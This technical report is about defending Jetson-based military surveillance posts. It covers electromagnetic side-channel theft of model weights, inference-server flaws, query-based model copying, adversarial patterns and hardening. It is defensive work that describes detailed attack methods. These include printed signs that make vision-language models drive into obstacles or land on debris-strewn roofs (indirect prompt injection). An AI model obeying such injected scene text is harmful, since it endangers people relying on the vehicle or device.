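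On a real GPU, many other registers change at the same time, so the correlation is much weaker. The number of traces needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so if the correlation drops from 0.1 to 0.01, an attacker needs about 100 times as many. Brosch and colleagues measured this effect on a programmable chip by varying how many multipliers ran at once. When they recorded the whole chip's power use, the attack failed with eight or more multipliers, even with 100,000 traces. An attacker therefore needs a small probe close to the part of the GPU that is running the computation.

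### BarraCUDA: two Jetson boards

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were apparently the first to recover weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. The paper appeared at the academic conference USENIX Security in August 2025.

The attack assumes that the attacker, like a captor, can open the device, place a probe and record traces while the model processes known inputs. The attacker must also know the network's layers and own an identical board, on which they learn when the GPU uses each weight. For 8-bit models, they must also be able to choose the inputs. Showing the camera pictures on a screen would add noise to the inputs, so a captor would probably have to replace the camera with a device that sends exact pixel values.

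The researchers removed each board's heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan and placed a probe between nearby capacitors. They targeted a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, with randomly chosen parameters (the weights, plus constants called biases that some layers add).

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |
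| Time to align traces | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Analysis time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 from two layers | 316 from one layer |

Alignment was necessary because the GPU's timing varies slightly from run to run. Most 8-bit weights needed far fewer traces than the maximum, and the average was about 300,000. The 9,564 parameters are less than 0.2% of the 5.3 million in a standard EfficientNet-B0.

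The attack stopped after the first layer on the Orin Nano because of how the GPU handles 8-bit numbers. One instruction multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds the products to the register at once. The researchers used single-channel images, so each register update in the first layer depended on only one weight, with 256 possible values. In deeper layers, each update depends on four unknown weights, which have 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations. On the Jetson Nano, the researchers tested about 35,000 candidates in six minutes. At that speed, testing 4.3 billion would take about 500 days for each group of four weights.

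An attacker can avoid this by setting three of the four inputs to zero. This is easy in the first layer, where the inputs are the picture itself, but a deeper layer's inputs come from the layers before it, so the attacker would need pictures that produce zeros in the right places. Many networks replace negative values with zero, which would help, but Horvath and colleagues left open whether the method works in practice.

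### Kraken: the tensor cores

*BarraCUDA* attacked the GPU's ordinary arithmetic cores, but larger networks usually run on its tensor cores. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the tensor cores of an Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. That layer had 32 filters of nine 8-bit weights each.

Tensor cores do more work at once, which would normally add noise, but the researchers were able to use some of that parallel work as signal. GPU programs run in groups of 32 threads, and in this network each group multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs at the same time. The researchers therefore predicted the total number of bit flips across all 16, rather than the flips in one register. They also combined several moments in each trace, because a filter reuses its weights as it moves across the image.

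*Kraken* gives conflicting figures for the average number of traces needed to recover a weight, with 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. In its best example, which combined three moments, the attack needed just over 10,000. *Kraken* contrasts its average with the "millions of traces" needed in *BarraCUDA*, but *BarraCUDA*'s attack also averaged about 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano. The average improvement is therefore between none and threefold, although the new target was harder and ran at a faster clock speed. An evaluator should plan on 100,000 to 300,000 traces and treat 10,000 as the best case for an attacker.

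This attack also required chosen inputs. Each result depended on four weights, so the researchers set three inputs to zero to recover one weight at a time. They did not extract the second layer.

A separate experiment in *Kraken* detected signals from one metre away, through glass. The target was an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card that can draw 450 watts, running a language model. The researchers assumed they already knew seven weights in a group and used 2 million traces to look for the eighth. They tried this in three parts of the model, with 5,106 candidates each time, and the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. The experiment showed that weight-dependent signals can travel a metre, but it did not extract a model, and the researchers call its practical use limited. It does not show that someone outside a post's fence could read the weights on a Jetson.

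### Identifying the network

Both attacks assume that the attacker already knows the network's structure, which is easier to discover than the weights. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a Jetson Nano running 15 well-known image networks. Some differences were visible to the naked eye, since each type of layer produces its own pattern and larger networks take longer to run. A classifier trained on the recordings identified the right network from a single recording 99% of the time.

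The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The researchers slowed the GPU to 76 MHz, used the same board for training and testing, and assumed the network was one of the 15. A custom network would take more work to identify, but it would still contain familiar types of layer.

Attackers can sometimes do this step with a cheap sensor. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues used a $3 magnetic sensor beside the power cable to reconstruct the structure of large networks running on desktop GPUs. The signal depended on the type of operation rather than the numbers being processed, so it could not reveal weights.

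The main danger for the operator of the 200 posts is that the structure may reveal which public model the detector started from. An attacker who knows this may already have most of the weights.

### How long a full theft would take

*BarraCUDA*'s figures allow a rough estimate for the whole of EfficientNet-B0 in 16-bit format:

5.3 million weights × 6 minutes = 31.8 million minutes, or about 60 years.

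That is for one graphics card running the analysis. The work divides easily, so 1,000 cards would need about 22 days. If renting a card costs 30 cents an hour, the total is about $160,000, within the OC3 budget of up to $1 million.

The estimate assumes that:

- the attacker already knows the structure and has collected suitable traces;
- every layer is as easy to attack as the first two;
- the attacker makes no mistakes that need correcting.

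The last assumption is doubtful. *SoK*, a 2024 review of physical side-channel attacks (not the mobile-device survey of the same short title), simulated small errors in the recovered weights of several image classifiers. MobileNet, one of them, stayed above 77.8% accuracy only if its recovered weights had a correlation of at least 0.9994 with the originals. The review put the best accuracy of existing attacks at 99.75%, which was not enough. Errors also spread, because an attacker uses the recovered early layers to calculate the inputs to later ones. But an attacker with training images could repair some of the damage by retraining the copy.

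The surveillance posts' detector is larger, at 100 megabytes, or about 100 million 8-bit weights. At five minutes per weight, recovering them would take 1,000 workers nearly a year, even if deeper layers were as easy to attack as the first. That is longer than the six months for which the threat model requires secrecy, but an OC4 adversary could shorten the time by renting more cards.

Fine-tuning can leave an attacker with far fewer weights to recover. Suppose an operator retrains only the last layer of a public EfficientNet-B0 to recognise ten types of vehicle. That layer has 1,280 × 10, or 12,800, weights. At six minutes each, recovering them would take one worker 53 days and 1,000 workers about 77 minutes. The attacker can also calculate the inputs to that layer exactly, because all the earlier layers are public. No one has demonstrated this attack on a Jetson, but an operator should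 count only the private weights when estimating how long a theft would take. Retraining every layer would remove much of the attacker's advantage.

Horvath and colleagues make the same point about language models with small adapters (sets of extra weights). However, they estimate that finding one 16-bit weight in the language model they studied could require testing up to 2⁴⁴ combinations. They consider this feasible for an attacker with enough computing power. At *BarraCUDA*'s speed, one card would need more than 5,000 years per weight, so the attack looks impractical without much faster methods.

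### What to infer for the AGX Orin

Neither *BarraCUDA* nor *Kraken* tested the AGX Orin, but it probably leaks too, because it runs TensorRT like the Orin Nano and probably uses the same chip design. Infrared photographs in *Kraken* show that the Orin Nano's chip has 16 GPU blocks, of which eight are active. The 64GB AGX Orin has twice as many active GPU cores, which corresponds to all 16 blocks being active.

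A larger GPU does not necessarily hide the signal. The first layer of the network in *Kraken* used only four of the Orin Nano's eight active blocks, and each of the four processed all the weights. A similarly small layer could leave most of the AGX Orin idle, and a probe over one busy block might be enough. Larger layers would spread across more blocks, which would add noise and might require several probes.

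Anyone who needs the number of traces or the best probe position for the AGX Orin will have to measure it on that device, because results from the Orin Nano don't carry over. The AGX Orin has a different circuit board, a metal plate over the chip and a GPU clock that can reach 1.3 GHz, compared with 625 MHz in *BarraCUDA* and 920 MHz in *Kraken*.

### Running a leakage test

An evaluator can test whether a model's weights leak without extracting them. The usual method, test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), compares two sets of electromagnetic traces. One weight keeps the same value throughout the first set and takes a new random value in each run of the second, while all other weights and inputs stay the same. If the traces differ consistently between the sets, the signal depends on that weight.

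At each point in the trace, the evaluator calculates

t = (mean of fixed set − mean of random set) / √(variance of fixed set / its number of traces + variance of random set / its number of traces)

A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as evidence of leakage. With 30,000 traces from a Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues found values beyond this threshold for the first weight in a filter.

For the surveillance posts, the test could go like this:

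1. **Prepare a spare device.** It should have the same module, carrier board, software, power mode and engine file as the posts. For the random set, the laboratory needs a version of the engine that allows it to change the weights.
2. **Check the equipment.** The evaluator first reproduces a published result on an Orin Nano. One of the probes in *BarraCUDA* picked up no GPU signal over the Orin Nano's chip, while a probe for higher frequencies did. Without this check, a clean result may only mean that the evaluator used the wrong probe.
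3. **Find the best position.** The evaluator scans the chip and nearby capacitors while the model runs.
4. **Record the two sets in random order.** Otherwise the device may warm up between sets and create a false difference. Changing a weight in TensorRT also requires the program to set up the GPU again, so the evaluator should do this before every run in both sets.
5. **Repeat the test with new traces.** A trace in *BarraCUDA* contained 150,000 or more points. With that many, about one would pass the threshold by chance even if nothing leaked. Real leakage should appear at the same point both times.
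6. **Try to recover some weights.** Leakage does not prove that an attacker can exploit it, so the evaluator should run the full correlation analysis on a few weights and record how many traces each takes.

The test should cover weights from early, middle and late layers. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) points out that, unlike a short cryptographic key, a network can have billions of parameters that leak differently from layer to layer.

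A pass means little if the evaluator recorded too few traces. For a constant difference between the sets, t grows with the square root of the number of traces. A weak leak that gives a t of 1 with 30,000 traces would give a t of about 26 with 20 million, the most that *BarraCUDA* needed. The report should therefore give the number of traces with the result, and that number should reflect how many a captor could collect. Storage may be a limit, since 20 million full traces of 400,000 one-byte samples take up 8 terabytes, but an evaluator can save space by keeping only the relevant part of each trace.

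The evaluator should also test whether the device leaks the data it processes, by keeping the weights fixed and varying the input. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded a language model running on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, another small computer. After training on labelled traces, they could identify with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words the model had produced. A second method searched the model's full vocabulary of about 128,000 word fragments. For words not seen in training, it ranked the correct one in the top 100 in 67% of cases. The researchers fixed the processor's speed and controlled the word's position in each reply, so an attack on ordinary use would be harder.

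Data leakage matters most when an adversary can get near a device that its owner is still using, such as a clinic's diagnostic computer. It matters less for a captured post, because the captor supplies the new inputs.

The laboratory should repeat the whole test after any change to the clock speed, TensorRT version or engine file, because each can alter the leakage.

### Reducing the leakage

| Measure | How it works | Cost | Effect on a captor |
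|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Metal blocks the field | Low, but it adds weight and must let heat escape | Small, because they can remove it |
| Noise | Unrelated activity hides the signal | Moderate, in power and GPU time | They need more traces |
| Shuffling | The GPU multiplies in a new random order each run | High, in custom GPU code and lost speed | They need many more traces |
| Masking | The program splits each secret value into random parts | Highest, with at least twice the multiplications | They must combine signals from several parts |

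Shielding is worth having where an adversary can approach a device but not open it. According to Horvath and colleagues, metal shielding would prevent leakage at a distance, but it is much less useful against someone who can put a probe on the chip.

Noise only delays an attacker. If it halves the correlation, they need about four times as many traces, or 1.2 million instead of 300,000.

Shuffling can be more effective. If the GPU processes nine weights in random order, each weight comes up at the expected moment in only one run out of nine. The correlation falls to about a ninth, so the number of traces needed rises about 81-fold, from 300,000 to 24 million. An attacker who adds together the signal from all nine moments can reduce that increase to about ninefold.

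Masking hides each weight by splitting it into random parts that add up to it. The program might represent a weight of 3 as 45 and −42 in one run, and as 17 and −14 in the next. It multiplies both parts by the input and adds the results at the end, which gives the same answer, but neither part alone reveals the weight. Operations that depend on the complete value, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are harder to mask. Masking also has a known weakness, since attackers can combine the signals from the separate parts. *Kraken*'s technique for combining moments comes from attacks on masked cryptography.

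*SoK* notes that existing countermeasures reduce speed and take up chip area, and an owner cannot add circuits to an Orin. TensorRT does not appear to offer shuffling or masking, so to use them an owner would have to replace NVIDIA's optimised code with their own. This is hard to justify for a whole detector, but it may be reasonable for one small private layer.

Horvath and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, which acknowledged them and recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage. This advice is sensible for a computer in a locked room, but it does not help once an adversary has captured the device and can open the case.

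The operator can still limit what a captor records, because the attack works only while the model runs. With the two-model arrangement suggested earlier for the 200 posts, someone who captures a switched-off post can record emissions from only the less valuable detector.

A limit on how often the model runs would also slow the attack. A captor can collect 3 million traces in 28 hours from a post that analyses 30 pictures a second. At one picture a second, 3 million traces would take 35 days and 20 million would take 231. The limit has to be in software that the captor can't change. A captor with four posts might still collect the traces four times as fast. One picture a second may be enough for a post that watches a slow border track, but not for a drone.

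An adversary will use a probe only if there is no easier way to get the model, such as copying it from memory or training an imitation on its outputs. An operator with a limited budget should close those routes before paying for custom GPU code.

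## Closing the routes in through inference software and inputs

An adversary can often begin copying a model from memory, or training an imitation of it, with ordinary software and no laboratory. A Jetson that runs a model has several programs that other small computers lack, and most of them read data from outside the device. Its camera is also an input, so someone can influence what the model reports without touching the device.

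### What local inference adds

| Part | What it takes in | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model loader | Model files | Code running as the inference program |
| Inference server | Requests from other programs or computers | The model, its data and control of its answers |
| Container software | Container images | Control of the whole device |
| GPU driver | Commands from any program allowed to use the GPU | Control of the Linux kernel, or a crash |
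| Debug ports and serial console | A cable | A login prompt or direct access to memory |
| Network services | Radio, Wi-Fi or cable traffic | A remote login |
| Camera and other sensors | The scene | Wrong output, with no software flaw needed |

A surveillance post needs few of these, because its inference program loads one fixed model and reads one camera. Developers add servers and containers for convenience while the design is still changing, and the extra software tends to stay in the fielded version.

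### Flaws in the inference software

#### Triton

Triton is NVIDIA's inference server, a program that loads models and answers other programs' requests for predictions. In August 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed three flaws that together could let someone take over the server remotely without logging in. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that the attack starts with an oversized request to the part of Triton that runs Python models. The resulting error message contains the name of a block of Triton's internal memory.

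Triton also lets clients pass data through shared memory by naming a block, but it did not check that the block belonged to the client. An attacker could submit the leaked name, then read and change Triton's internal memory. According to Wiz, the attacker could potentially use this access to run code on the server, steal its models and alter their answers. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

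Wiz described the attack on servers, but it probably works on Jetson too. NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Support for Jetson and JetPack* shows that JetPack 5 supports both features the attack needs, and release notes for a newer Jetson build, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of server*, still list system shared memory. Version 25.07 is no longer new enough, because Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) records an authentication bypass in every version before 26.03. The flaw is rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and the record lists no exception for Jetson.

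For edge devices, NVIDIA recommends building Triton into the owner's program through its C interface instead of sending it requests over a network protocol. An attacker on the network then has no port to send the oversized request to. A post with a single model can skip Triton and call TensorRT directly.

#### The Container Toolkit

A program in a container shares the device's Linux kernel but should see only its own files. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives such programs access to the GPU. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that let a malicious container take full control of the device. When the toolkit sets up a container, it runs a helper program outside the container with administrator rights. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, including one that makes a program load extra code, so a malicious image could run an attacker's code with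 those rights. The flaw is rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes it.

The flaw probably doesn't affect a Jetson running toolkit version 1.16.2 with default settings. JetPack 6.2.2 still supplied that version, according to a user in the forum thread *JetPack 7.2 Q2 2026 Timeline* whose Orin devices were undergoing a security assessment. A scanner would flag the version because it is older than the fix. But Wiz notes that versions before 1.17.5 have the flaw only in "CDI mode", one of several ways to connect a container to the GPU. Jetsons normally use another, "CSV mode", as NVIDIA's *Release Notes* confirm for Thor.

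An owner who upgraded to 1.17.5, 1.17.6 or 1.17.7 as a precaution may have made things worse. The change list in *NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.18.0* shows that NVIDIA didn't stop adding the helper in CSV mode until 1.18.0, which suggests that those three versions ran it on Jetson.

The user's assessors were still right to want a newer toolkit. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes a flaw with a severity score of 8.5 in every version up to 1.19.0. An attacker can change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, version 1.19.1 contains the fix.

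#### Message handling copied between engines

Programs that run large language models often consist of several processes that exchange messages. Oligo Security, another security company, found that many of these programs unpacked the messages with the unsafe pickle format. Some also accepted messages over the network without checking the sender, so anyone who could reach the port could run code on the machine. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* traces the flaw through vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it along with useful code, and the vulnerable file in SGLang is labelled at the top as adapted from vLLM.

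TensorRT-LLM fixed the flaw by checking a code that proves each message came from a process with the right key. vLLM fixed it by switching to a newer engine, and Oligo Security calls SGLang's fixes incomplete. In 2026, Orca Security reported more unsafe uses of pickle in SGLang, although one of them can be exploited only if an operator opens a malicious file.

These engines run on Jetson, and NVIDIA announced support for vLLM and SGLang with JetPack 7. The vLLM flaw affected models split across several machines, so a single Jetson would not normally have opened the vulnerable connection. NVIDIA fixed the TensorRT-LLM flaw in version 0.18.2, but it based its Jetson branch on version 0.12, so anyone using that branch should check whether it received the fix. Any of these engines should accept connections only from the device itself, which the owner can check with a port scan from a second computer.

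#### TensorRT and the drivers

Accepting models as ONNX files is safer than accepting them as pickle files, but the program that reads ONNX can also have flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Improper Validation of Array Index* (2026) reports that TensorRT failed to check an array index given in an ONNX file, so a malicious file could write past the end of an array and run code. NVIDIA has issued a fix. Flaws like this are a good reason to convert models on an isolated laboratory computer that holds no signing keys, and to leave the ONNX reader off fielded devices.

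Two more TensorRT flaws from 2026 show how quickly a release becomes outdated. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24188* lists one that affects versions before 10.16.1 on all platforms. *CVE-2026-24227* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists another in versions before 11.0 that may allow code to run when TensorRT unpacks untrusted data.

| Component | Version needed for the fixes above | JetPack 6.2.2 | JetPack 7.2 | JetPack 7.2.2 |
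|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRT | 11.0 or later (check NVIDIA's bulletin for the ONNX flaw) | 10.3 | 10.16.2 | 11.4.1 |
| Container Toolkit | 1.19.1 | 1.16.2 | 1.19 | 1.19.1 |

NVIDIA provides no separate disk image for JetPack 7.2.2, so owners install 7.2.1 and upgrade it. They should then check the toolkit's version on the device rather than on the release page. Triton comes as a separate container, so upgrading JetPack does not upgrade it.

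Drivers are harder to isolate because they run inside the kernel. In 2025 NVIDIA fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-33177, in NvMap, the driver that allocates memory for the GPU. The flaw let a local program claim so much memory that other programs could fail. NVIDIA's *JetPack releases with Security Fixes* offers the fix as a package or as source code. An owner with a custom kernel has to rebuild it from the source.

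An attacker within radio range can get in through a Wi-Fi driver. Ubuntu's *USN-8631-3* (2026) fixed a flaw that could let such an attacker inject packets into a mesh network. The notice covers the kernel for NVIDIA's IGX computers, so Jetson owners have to check their own kernel for the fix. A post that reaches headquarters over a dedicated radio can leave out Wi-Fi support.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

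Even if none of these flaws exists and the weights stay encrypted everywhere an adversary can look, someone who has captured a post can still feed it images for as long as they like and train their own model on its outputs.

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) measured how well image classifiers can be copied by querying them. The researchers sent 60,000 photographs from a public collection to classifiers whose structure and training data they treated as unknown, then trained copies on the probabilities returned. A classifier of everyday objects was 78.8% accurate and its copy 75.4%. A classifier of bird species was 76.5% accurate and its copy 68.0%. The copies fell short most where the public photographs least resembled the classifier's task. An adversary copying a classifier of military vehicles would avoid this problem if it had pictures of such vehicles.

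A post that analyses 30 pictures a second answers 60,000 queries in 33 minutes. Limiting it to one picture a second would add months to an electromagnetic attack, but answering 60,000 queries would still take only about 17 hours. Copying a detector may take more queries because it also outputs each object's location, but a captor has time for many times 60,000.

An exact copy of a model is much harder to get than an imitation. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes how to recover a network of 100,000 weights almost perfectly from about 3 million queries. The method needs a simple network and very precise numerical outputs. A detector with 100 million weights that reports rounded scores is far beyond what it can handle, so the operator should expect attackers to produce imitations.

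Whether the captor can see the answers matters more than the number of queries. A post that encrypts its storage and its reports may show the captor very little. But if it transmits only when it sees a vehicle, each transmission reveals one answer, even if nobody can decrypt the message. The operator can avoid this by having the post send a message of the same size every minute, whatever it has seen. At 200 bytes a message, that is 288 kilobytes a day. Transmitting every minute also makes the post easier to locate by radio, so on a contested border the operator may prefer to let a captor have those answers.

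### Patterns that hide an object

An adversary can also use a captured post, or an imitation of its model, to search for an adversarial input, which is a picture or object altered to make a model fail. Because all 200 posts run the same model, a pattern that hides a truck from one should hide it from the rest.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Song, Eykholt and colleagues, 2018) tested this on printed stop signs. The researchers used the weights of YOLOv2, an object detector, to calculate a pattern that would stop it from detecting the sign. They varied the sign's simulated distance and angle during the calculation so that the pattern would work in real viewing conditions, then filmed the results.

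| Test | Frames in which the detector missed the sign |
|---|---|
| YOLOv2 indoors | Over 85% |
| YOLOv2 outdoors, full poster | 72.5% |
| YOLOv2 outdoors, stickers only | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN indoors, poster made for YOLOv2 | 85.9% |
| Faster R-CNN outdoors, same poster | 40.2% |

The last two rows most closely match the situation of a captor who has only an imitation of the model, because the researchers designed the poster without using Faster R-CNN. The poster still fooled that detector outdoors in two frames out of five. Both detectors are old, and a truck is larger and more varied in shape than a stop sign, so these rates do not predict how a current vehicle detector would perform. The operator's laboratory can find out by testing printed patterns on its own model.

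A per-frame miss rate also overstates the danger to a post that watches continuously. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 72.5% of frames would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of missing all 30 frames in a second (0.725^30). In practice, combining frames helps much less than this, because a pattern that works at one distance and angle tends to work in the next frame too.

The captor can sometimes attack the model directly, without building an imitation. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020) changes square regions of a picture at random and keeps the changes that lower the model's confidence in the right answer. It needed fewer than 200 queries per picture, on average, to fool each of three image classifiers. Those tests used digital changes to stored pictures. A printed pattern takes many more queries because it has to work from many viewpoints. Attacks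 that use only the model's final decision, without a confidence score, typically need thousands. At 30 pictures a second, 10,000 queries take less than six minutes.

The government could train four different detectors and give each to 50 posts, so that a pattern found on one would be less reliable against the other 150. But an adversary who made four captures in a year would, on average, end up with 2.7 of the four versions. This approach delays the attacker but requires training and testing four models.

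### Text that a model obeys

A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words, sometimes follows an instruction painted on a wall, something an ordinary detector cannot do. The model receives the operator's instructions and the contents of the scene as one stream of data, and nothing in its design reliably separates the two.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a printed sign could take control of a small robotic car. The car's camera faced another vehicle blocking the way, so the right decision was to stop. The researchers searched by computer for the wording and colours most likely to make the model drive on, then printed the result and placed it on or beside the other vehicle.

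| Model | Drove on with no sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL2.5, 8 billion weights | 17% | 54% | 42% |

The second row is the relevant one for a Jetson, because GPT-4o runs only on OpenAI's servers. InternVL's weights are public and would take up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which fits on an AGX Orin. InternVL's lower figures offer little reassurance, since it made the dangerous choice in 17% of cases with no attack. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o is more vulnerable because it reads better, so upgrading to a more capable model may make this attack easier.

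In its explanations, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision but proceeded because the sign implied that it was safe. In a separate simulation, a drone always chose a clear roof for an emergency landing until a debris-strewn roof carried a sign, and then it chose that roof in 92% of runs. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked on a driving model, so guards who read only English might not notice one.

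The attacker in these tests knows the operator's instructions to the model and can try signs on a copy of the model beforehand. Someone who has captured a device may have both the instructions and a copy. The wording of a sign mattered more than its colours. Signs designed on one set of pictures mostly worked on others, so an adversary can prepare a sign in a laboratory and use it at a post they have never visited.

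Telling the model to ignore all text would cause other accidents. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports that an unprotected model followed an advertisement's instruction to turn right in one edited street scene and drove past a "road closed" sign in another. The paper's proposed defence compares the text with the rest of the picture. If a sign says a roof is safe but people are standing on it, the system treats the sign as misleading. This helps when the scene contradicts the text, but nothing on an empty road contradicts a false "road closed" sign.

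Documents carry the same risk. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that text on a web page could redirect an assistant that read it, and called this indirect prompt injection. If a Jetson is used to translate captured documents at a field post, a page could contain a line asking the model to leave out a name. The model may follow that instruction, whereas a human interpreter would find it suspicious.

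Restricting what the model's output can do is a more dependable remedy. If a drone's flight software accepts only the commands "hold", "continue" and "return", and checks each against the drone's obstacle sensor, a misleading sign can at worst make the model choose the wrong command. The model in a translation device should have no way to send messages or delete files.

### Hardening the device, step by step

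The first measures below remove a route completely and add no runtime overhead. The later ones only make an attack harder to carry out or easier to notice.

**Removing unneeded services.** The owner should build the fielded system from a minimal image rather than strip down a developer's desktop. NVIDIA's standard image makes a Jetson appear as a network card and a serial console to any computer connected to its USB port. Developers find this useful, but in the field it gives anyone with a cable a way to connect. The owner should remove this feature, along with remote desktops, notebook servers, compilers and Wi-Fi. This stops most remote intruders and anyone who has only a few minutes and a cable. A technician can check the result by connecting a second computer to each port and scanning for anything that responds.

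The program that runs the model needs only the camera, the GPU and a way to hand over its results, so it should run under its own account, without administrator rights, a network connection or permission to write to system files. A separate program should hold the radio credentials and accept only short messages in a fixed format. An attacker who takes over the inference program through a malformed model or picture then can't use the radio to send the weights out. A container can help set these limits, but Wiz warns against relying on containers alone and recommends a stronger barrier such as a virtual machine. Using a virtual machine is difficult on Orin because NVIDIA does not appear to support giving one access to the GPU.

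**Restricting access to devices.** Linux represents the GPU, cameras and serial ports as files with permissions, so the owner can let only the inference account use the GPU. Programs running under other accounts then can't use the GPU to attack its driver, flip bits in memory or time memory accesses to see what else is running. Developers sometimes start a container in "privileged" mode to get a camera working, which removes these restrictions. An assessor should check for that setting first.

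**The inference program should check the engine file's signature and version at load.** It has to read the file into memory once, check that copy and pass the same copy to TensorRT. If it checks the file on disk and then opens it again, an attacker can swap the file in between. The Container Toolkit flaw of July 2026 came from the same kind of mistake. This check stops altered models and malformed files, including those aimed at the TensorRT flaws above. It does not protect against poisoned training data or an administrator who reads the memory.

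The post can limit its outputs to what headquarters needs to know, which may be only that two trucks passed at 14:10. It can then leave out confidence scores, runner-up classes and exact outlines, which help an attacker train an imitation or refine a pattern that fools the model. Operators use confidence scores to sort false alarms, so a reasonable compromise is to report them in three broad bands. An attacker can still train an imitation, but it will take more queries or be less accurate.

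**Cross-checking sensors.** A printed pattern that hides a truck from a camera does not change the truck's engine heat or weight, so a thermal camera or ground-vibration sensor can reveal what the main detector missed. The post should report any disagreement between sensors rather than try to settle it alone. A second camera feeding the same model adds little, since the same pattern may fool both. If wind, deer and farm machinery cause five false alarms a day at each of 200 posts, headquarters has 1,000 to review, and its staff will soon ignore them. The laboratory should set the reporting threshold using recordings from the real sites, then drive a truck with a printed pattern past a few posts to see whether anyone at headquarters reacts.

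## Updating, attesting and erasing deployed devices

A surveillance post may run for five years after passing its initial tests. In that time its operator has to send it fixes and check that it still runs the right software, and should expect to lose some of the other posts in the fleet. NVIDIA has extended the product life of its commercial Orin modules to early 2032, which is just long enough to cover five years of service for a post issued at the end of 2026. A JetPack branch usually gets new features for about two years and only fixes after that, so the operator will probably have to move the fleet to a new branch at least once.

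### Updates that can fail safely

Jetson keeps two copies of its start-up software, in separate slots, so that a device can still start after a bad update. NVIDIA's *Update and Redundancy* describes how the owner packs new software into a signed file called a capsule. At the next restart, UEFI writes the capsule's contents to the inactive slot, and the device starts from that slot. If the new software doesn't start, the bootloader marks the slot as unbootable and returns to the old one. A status code records the result, and each post should include it in its next report. Keeping two copies of the Linux system is a separate option that uses more disk space.

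The spare slot can also help an attacker, because after an update it usually still holds the previous version, with whatever flaw the update fixed. An adversary who damages the current slot may get the post to start from the old one. Once the new version has run well for about a week, the owner should install the same capsule in the other slot, and only then raise the minimum version for rollback protection, since raising it earlier would leave the post without a working spare.

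Unless the owner supplies certificates, NVIDIA's tool signs update capsules with test certificates that anyone can download. NVIDIA warns that this leaves updates highly vulnerable. A fused module should still refuse to run start-up software the owner didn't sign, but an attacker could corrupt a slot or install an old signed release. The owner has to build their own certificates into UEFI, and a laboratory should confirm that a post rejects a capsule signed with the test certificates.

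A capsule can also carry a new encrypted key blob (EKB). If every post has its own OemK1, no post can decrypt another's EKB, so a capsule for the whole fleet must omit the EKB.

NVIDIA's *Over-the-Air Update* describes how to update Linux with either individual packages from NVIDIA's server or a complete image. Complete images suit the posts better because they need no internet connection and leave every post with identical software. They have worked on encrypted disks since Jetson Linux 35.5.0. An engine file normally runs only on the TensorRT version that built it, so an image with a new TensorRT version also needs a new engine file.

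At one megabit a second, a 50-megabyte capsule takes about seven minutes to send and a 5-gigabyte image takes 11 hours. The operator can therefore send urgent fixes to the start-up software by radio and have technicians carry the images on a drive. Checking the signature reveals any change made in transit, but the drive also needs encryption if it contains the model.

### How long a fix leaves posts exposed

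Suppose technicians install a fix at a steady pace. The average post then waits half the total time, so the exposure in device-days is 200 × days ÷ 2. With the 2% yearly risk of capture assumed earlier, the result is:

| | Fix reaches all posts in 30 days | In 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed device-days | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Expected captures of an unfixed post | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Chance of at least one | 15% | 48% |

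If every post had to wait until the last day, the exposure would double to 6,000 or 24,000 device-days. Updating the posts nearest the border first lowers the risk without extra work. Faster updates would not have helped most operators during the 106 days between ONEKEY's report of the 2026 disk-key flaw and its publication, because they did not know about the flaw. That period adds another 21,200 device-days.

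### Checking what a post is running

On Orin, attestation (signed evidence of the software a device started with) comes from the firmware TPM (fTPM), a program in the TEE that does the job of a PC's security chip. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* explains that each start-up stage hashes the next one and adds the result to a register. No program can set a register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

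new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. To check a post:

1. Headquarters sends it a random number.
2. The fTPM signs that number together with the register values.
3. Headquarters checks the signature against the post's own certificate.
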